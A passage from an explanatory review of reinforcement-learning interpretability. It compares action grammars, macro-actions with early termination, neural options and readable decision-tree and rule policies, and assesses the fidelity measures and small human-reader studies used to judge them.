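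Suppose the agent is partway through the Beam Rider sequence and the next move, an 8, has a value of 1.0. An enemy has appeared to the lower right, and the best single move is worth 1.3. Then d is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 0.26. If d has recently averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold for z = 1 is 0.20 and the agent stops the sequence. With z = 2, the threshold is 0.30 and the agent continues. It would also continue with z = 1 if d had recently averaged 0.20 with the same standard deviation. To predict where the macro-action will end, a reader therefore needs the network's values for the current screen and a record of d over the preceding steps.

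The agents often stopped their moves early. For each game, Christodoulou and colleagues took the best agent trained with soft actor-critic and compared the length of the moves it chose with the length it carried out. The table shows the results for six of the 20 games.

| Game | Average length chosen | Average length carried out | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 126.9 | 8.1 | 6% |
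| Battle Zone | 63.4 | 6.0 | 9% |
| Asterix | 58.3 | 9.8 | 17% |
| Beam Rider | 12.2 | 5.8 | 48% |
| Enduro | 14.8 | 12.0 | 81% |
| Freeway | 15.8 | 15.2 | 96% |
| All 20 games | 20.0 | 6.9 | 34% |

The overall average makes the problem look more widespread than it is. Without Assault, Battle Zone and Asterix, the average is 8.9 steps chosen and 6.7 carried out, or 75 per cent. So in most games a chosen macro-action's label moderately overstates what the agent does, and in a few it describes almost nothing the agent does. But the figures also include single moves, which the agent can't cut short, so the macro-actions must have lost a larger share of their steps than the table shows. If the agent dropped the 16-step Beam Rider sequence after four steps, it would have moved without firing.

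Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent does no worse if it stops an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) gives a version of the proof for agents that maximise their average reward per step. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the original proof assumes exact values and a fixed top-level policy, whereas a learning agent has only estimates and a policy that keeps changing. The AG-RL agents had only estimates too, but in Qbert they scored higher with Abandon Ship than without it. Training for reward therefore favours macro-actions that the agent can drop, even though ones that run to the end would be easier for a reader to interpret.

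### What the networks still decide

A grammar-based agent of this kind leaves several decisions to learned networks:

- which unit to start, since the network's values rank the macro-actions alongside the single moves,
- when to break off, since Abandon Ship uses the same network's values,
- how to act within a unit, if the units are options instead of macro-actions.

Harvey and colleagues' system is an example of the last case. When they used their grammar to train new agents, each skill was a neural network that imitated the recorded actions, and separate classifiers learned where the skill could start and where it should end. Given a rule such as "wood, table", the agent performed the wood skill and then the table skill. The grammar therefore fixed the order of the skills but not the actions within them. The readable layer of NEXUS likewise does not specify individual actions.

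The classifiers meant to detect the end of a skill were weak. Their F1 score, which is 1 only for a classifier that finds every ending and raises no false alarms, was 0.53 in Craftax and 0.11 in Minecraft. For Minecraft, Harvey and colleagues stopped using them and let each skill run for up to 64 steps. An agent following "wood, table" in Minecraft might therefore turn to the table because the time for collecting wood had run out, whereas a reader would expect it to do so once it had the wood.

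### Summary and constraint

A grammar can summarise past behaviour or constrain future behaviour, and a reader can conclude much less from a summary. Lange and Faisal's grammar for the five-disk Towers of Hanoi summarises one solution. It shows that the solution contains bafbcd three times, but not that the agent will play this sequence again or that it chose the sequence as a single decision. The grammar also doesn't limit what the agent can do next, because the agent keeps the six single moves when it gains the macro-actions and can still produce any sequence.

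If the agent could use only the units baf and bc, every b would be followed by a or c, and a reader could rule out "b, d" without looking at the top-level policy. But the agent could never use d or e, and the shortest solution needs both. Yunis and colleagues' robots come closer to this constraint, because their 16 skills replaced the original actions on a new task.

A macro-action in an AG-RL agent lies between the two, since it constrains behaviour only from when the agent chooses it until the agent drops it. Advocates can reply that this constraint is still useful, because a fixed macro-action that runs to its end is completely predictable once chosen, whereas predicting a neural option's moves requires running its network. This argument is strong for Lange and Faisal's agents but weaker for AG-RL, where the agent's moves are guaranteed to match the string only until it breaks off. It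 follows nearly the whole string in Freeway, but only about a sixteenth of it in Assault. Researchers could restore full predictability by switching Abandon Ship off, though the Qbert results suggest that the agent would score less.

Any fixed sequence would be just as predictable, though, whether or not a grammar produced it. A better argument for grammars is that their role in the agent is easy to test. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot policies that write out their reasoning, separates behavioural faithfulness from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess the first from observed behaviour alone, but the second requires interventions, like those on the Sokoban network. To intervene on a macro-action, a researcher only has to change one letter of bafbcd and let the agent play. If the agent uses the rule as a unit, its moves will change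 the next time it chooses that unit and reaches the altered letter, whereas they will stay the same if the grammar is only a summary.

### Tests of other readable summaries

Nobody seems to have measured how well an action grammar, used as a summary, predicts an agent's behaviour in new situations. Researchers have done this for other symbolic descriptions of policies, such as decision trees and logical rules. Their usual measure is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) also uses fidelity to evaluate three kinds of simple model that imitate Atari agents.

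Fidelity can be high simply because an agent usually takes the same action. If an agent shoots in 90 per cent of states, the description "always shoot" scores 90 per cent. In an extreme case, *ReShap* left out one of its three models in two games because the records of one type of agent there contained fewer than two different actions. A one-word description would have matched those records every time.

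Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, studied two agents that fetched shelves in a simulated warehouse. A program searched for the shortest logical rules that fitted the agents' recorded decisions. Under one rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Veronese and colleagues describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful. They also measured how often the rules implied the action an agent performed. For the whole set of rules, this rate rose during training from about 8 per cent to a peak of almost 30 per cent.

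Even at their best, the rules accounted for less than a third of what the agents did. The measure is also lenient, because it ignores cases where the rules imply an action that the agent didn't take. Rules that always implied every action would score 100 per cent. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving around, which Veronese and colleagues attribute to the many equivalent ways of moving. For example, an agent can turn right by turning left three times. This would also be a problem for a grammar, because the two ways of turning share no repeated phrase. The rates generally fell in other versions of the warehouse, especially larger ones, although the rules for loading still did fairly well.

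A description can also agree with the agent almost always and still miss what matters. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, rewrote neural policies as programs in the logic language Prolog and proved a limit on the reward lost if the program takes over from the network:

loss ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, and ε is the share of the time, discounted like the rewards, that the program and the network disagree. If R is 1, γ is 0.99 and they disagree 1 per cent of the time, the limit on the loss is 200. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no loss could exceed 200 anyway. In this case, 99 per cent agreement guarantees nothing about the loss, because the disagreements might be harmless or might include every decision that matters.

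Garrido-Merchán therefore weighted each disagreement by the reward lost because of it. In a small game with a key and a door, this tightened the limit by a median factor of about 13,700. The calculation used exact values for the game's 16,944 reachable states, and an Atari game has far too many states for that.

Garrido-Merchán also ran the program in place of the network, which makes it faithful by definition, and edited it wherever doing so raised the reward. In the key-and-door game, the edited program reached the best possible score in every run. In a related game, nine rules about objects and their relations, learned on an 8×8 grid, also worked on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. Where the state was only a list of measurements, as in balancing a pole, the program earned less reward than decision trees.

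Lange and Faisal's straight-line grammars can't replace the network in this way because they can't respond to the state. If used as a policy, their five-disk grammar would solve the Towers of Hanoi from the usual starting position, but from most other arrangements it would soon attempt an illegal move.

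## What tests with human readers show

A description can match every decision an agent makes and still be too hard for people to follow. No published study appears to have compared how well people understand a grammar's macro-actions and neural options from the same task. Lange and Faisal report no test with readers, and Emunds and colleagues leave one to future work. The closest evidence comes from studies of other readable policies, mostly decision trees, and from a few studies of whether grouping an agent's behaviour into larger steps helps people understand it.

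### Decision trees against a small network

The experiment closest to a direct comparison appears in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020). Fifteen people completed an online questionnaire about agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Each person worked with a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. A rule list is a tree with a single line of questions, where a yes gives the action and a no leads to the next question. For each policy, participants received five states of the cart and pole, worked out what the agent would do, and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. Working out the agent's action from a given state is forward simulation, the task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

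Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with both. The difference in time was very consistent across participants. Silva and colleagues used Friedman's test, which ranked the three policies by time for each person, and got a statistic of 26. With 15 people and three policies, the statistic would be 30 if everyone's ranking were the same and about 2 on average if the rankings were random.

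The results they discuss are ratings and times, though, not the share of correct predictions, and a person can answer quickly but wrongly. People may also not be fastest with the format they like best. The tree had the larger lead over the network in ratings, and the list had the larger lead in time, but the gap between the tree and the list could be due to chance.

Silva and colleagues simplified the network to make the arithmetic less frustrating, by removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to two values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The gap between trees and networks is therefore probably larger than in the study, at least for people who have to calculate the output by hand.

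Silva and colleagues showed that people struggle to simulate a network from its weights, and advocates of neural options don't deny this. But researchers interpret neural options from their behavior, not their weights. Bacon and colleagues plotted when each option ran, and Kobayashi and colleagues named their codes by watching where the ant went.

A decision tree also differs from a grammar because it responds to the state and picks one action at a time, which makes it more like the rules in NEXUS than a production rule. Readers can use a tree to see when the agent will do something, but they need a macro-action to see what the agent will do next once it has started. Good results for flat trees therefore don't show whether people can understand units that last several steps.

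The study also shows what can be lost in making a tree readable. During training, each question in the tree was soft and used a weighted sum of all the measurements of the state. To make the tree readable, Silva and colleagues kept only the measurement with the largest weight at each question and turned the result into a sharp threshold. Suppose a question gives the pole's angle a weight of 1.5 and the cart's position a weight of 0.2, with a threshold of 0.3. The readable version tests only whether the angle is above 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2.

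In the pole task, this step barely changed the tree's average reward, which went from 500 to 499.5, but the list's fell to 414.4. In a spacecraft-landing task, the same step cut the tree's reward from 97.9 to −88. A reader could probably follow the landing tree just as easily, but it describes a much worse policy than the one learned in training.

### Ratings from experts

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a system that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then rewrites the tree as a short Python program. Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine learning practitioners four policies for the game Pong: a set of polynomial equations, a list of numerical rules, a set of logical rules from NUDGE, and a Python program from INTERPRETER. The practitioners only rated the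 policies, scoring each from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which properties of the game mattered, how well they could follow the choice of action, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it.

The Python program came first in the comparison and NUDGE second, but the respondents never had to predict what an agent would do. According to the questionnaire, they did "not have to carefully read" the policies and only needed to understand the principle of each. They were also asked for their names, which may have led some of them to rate the researchers' own system more favorably. The scores reflect the first impressions of people who read code for work and may well have already preferred Python to polynomials. Lay readers might rank the four policies differently. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and want to repeat it with people outside machine learning.

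A first impression is an especially poor guide to trust, which the questionnaire defined as being able to check that the policy selects the right action for the right reasons. One Pong program in the paper has six tests, one of which uses the height of the opponent's paddle where the height of the ball would make more sense. The two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated in the normal game, so the program plays well, but it does worse in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Someone who skimmed the program could easily miss this and give it a high score for trust.

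Kohler and colleagues repaired the fault by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's. They also added a line to the start of a Seaquest program that makes the submarine go up when there is a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. These repairs are better evidence than the ratings because they show people using a readable policy to correct a program's behaviour. However, Kohler and colleagues had designed the system, and earlier research had described both problems, so they knew what to look for.

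A grammar may not offer much of this benefit. Both repairs concerned conditions, namely what the agent should look at and when it should go up. Anyone can change a letter in a macro-action such as bafbcd, but a macro-action has no conditions. If the agent starts one at the wrong moment, the fault is in the top-level policy, which Lange and Faisal's grammar doesn't make any easier to read or correct.

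### Right answers without meaning

Two later studies did ask people to predict an action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* describes a test with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap*, by an overlapping team, describes one with 50. In both, participants looked at a decision tree that imitates a neural agent and at states from the game Ms. Pac-Man, and inferred which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the participants' answers, how long they took, and how much they trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

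The trees don't mention ghosts or pellets. They use 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and both papers acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. One of the four questions in *ReShap* gives feature 2 as about 6,188, feature 4 as 765 and feature 12 as about 6,893. The tree in the SILVER study handles such a state as follows:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173? Yes, so go left.
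2. Is feature 4 at most 2,305? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,695? Yes, so choose action 7.

A participant can do this task correctly without knowing what any of the features measures or what action 7 does, because it tests whether people can compare numbers and follow branches. A grammar can also be simulatable without its meaning being understood. Anyone who has the key to the letters can replay bafbcd correctly without noticing that it stops one move before the three-disk tower is complete.

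It is also not certain which tree the 50 participants read. The questions in *ReShap* concern features 2, 4 and 12, with values in the thousands, but its worked example for the tree it cites uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The questions fit the tree from the earlier SILVER study much better. The participants may therefore have read a tree made by the older method, in which case their answers don't directly concern the newer method's policies.

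Participants saw only one format, so even perfect answers would not show that trees are easier to read than other formats. The SILVER abstract nevertheless states that the method substantially improves human understanding. Both papers describe a second task, in which participants watch clips of the original agent and its imitation and rate their trust in each, but their lists of measures include only one trust rating, for the tree. Neither paper mentions the participants' results when it discusses its findings, although *ReShap* shows the distribution of answers in charts.

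A future study could separate the two properties by asking participants, after they had named the action, what the agent was trying to do. They might be able to answer if the tree mentioned the distance to the nearest ghost, but presumably not if it used thresholds on "feature 12".

### Whether larger steps help

None of these policies has a hierarchy. The arguments for grammars and for options both assume that people understand behaviour better when it is divided into larger units. Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of a similar idea in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*.

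The program uses a neural network to compress each image of a game into a short list of numbers. It then groups images that are alike and close together in time, and shows one typical image for each group in order, which reduces a long recording to a sequence of major states. This is a form of segmentation, but the groups are based on what the screen looks like and needn't match any skill the agent has.

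Takagi and colleagues tested nine people from computer science who had no expertise in reinforcement learning. In each question, participants watched an animation and chose which of six agents' records it matched. They did this for five Atari games, once with complete recordings of the six agents and once with the abstracted chains. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats for any game, and neither did how confident participants felt or how difficult they found the task.

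This doesn't show that the two formats are equally good, because a study of nine people would probably miss anything but a very large difference. Each format got nine answers per game. Even if all nine were right with one format, the difference would have been significant on the test that Takagi and colleagues used only if four or fewer were right with the other.

Most participants agreed that the abstracted interface was useful, even though it hadn't measurably helped them. If researchers had collected only opinions, as Kohler and colleagues did with their experts, the abstraction would have looked like a success. A grammar's parse tree may similarly please readers without improving their predictions.

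*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which a person and a robot take part in a scavenger hunt. The person's picture of the situation may differ from the robot's, which can make the robot's plan look senseless. The robot explains its plan by pointing out the differences, grouping related ones under a shared intention. It can state only the intention or go down a level and give the details. It learns how to choose and order these explanations from the behaviour of human experts.

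Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared the method with two others and report that hierarchical explanations led to better task performance, greater trust and a better grasp of the situation. Measuring performance is valuable because it shows what people could do with an explanation, not only whether they liked it.

The finding about mental effort is less clear. The hypothesis was that hierarchical explanations would keep effort steady, but according to the abstract, they reduced it. The hypothesis also depends on effort being correlated with the cost of replanning, defined as the difference between the cost of the plan the person expects and the cost of the robot's plan. If the person expects a route that costs 10, and the robot takes one that costs 14 because a door is locked, the difference is 4. Assuming this correlation is a sensible starting point, but a reason can be hard to grasp even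 when it barely changes the cost of the plan.

The study supports the idea that people benefit from hearing about an intention before the details. It gives little support to discovered hierarchies of either kind, because no algorithm had to discover the units. The robot started with a set of options and a model of the world written in named facts, so its explanations had meaning from the beginning. The result therefore fits best with the view that people supply the meaning. If the robot had grouped its explanations under rules like bafbcd, the hierarchy might have helped much less.

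### Whether proxies can stand in for readers

Because so few studies have tested people, most comparisons use proxies such as the number of rules or the time a program takes to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim preferred proxies that experiments with people had validated. Silva and colleagues provide a little such evidence for flat policies, since people needed less time for a tree or a list than for a network that required more arithmetic. There seems to be no such evidence for grammars. The length of a macro-action probably predicts how long a person takes to replay it, but nobody appears to have tested whether people understand an agent better when its grammar has fewer rules.

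Proxies can also measure the wrong thing. Kohler and colleagues used running time as a sign of interpretability alongside their survey of experts. In Pong, the Python version of their decision tree took about 10 microseconds per decision. The version that ran inside a standard software library took about 204, and the neural network took about 332. By this measure, the slower tree was much closer to the network than to the other version of the same tree. Most of the twentyfold difference between the trees came from the software, not from anything a reader would have to work out. Their later method, unfolding, removes this fault, but a test of readers' answers would not have had it.

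The human measures don't always agree either. Participants may have rated the tree highest but used the list fastest, and they found the abstracted recordings useful without becoming more accurate. A proxy that predicts speed can therefore fail to predict preference or accuracy, so researchers have to decide which of these they mean by "easier to interpret" before they choose a proxy. Their choice would largely determine whether grammars or neural options are rated as easier to interpret, since length favours macro-actions and a count of nameable outcomes might favour neural options.

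Researchers could test this directly by training agents on one task with three kinds of unit: macro-actions from a grammar, macro-actions learned by a neural network, and neural options. Half of the participants would see a name for each unit, and the other half would see only a code such as G0034. After studying the descriptions and some recordings, all participants would predict the agent's next moves in new situations and say what would have changed in the world by the time the unit ended. Comparing their accuracy on the two kinds of macro-action would show the effect of the grammar, and comparing the two groups of participants would show the effect of the names.

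Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose readers of one format predict correctly 60 per cent of the time and readers of another 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 150 independent answers for each format. Silva and colleagues collected 75 predictions per format, and these weren't independent because each person made five.
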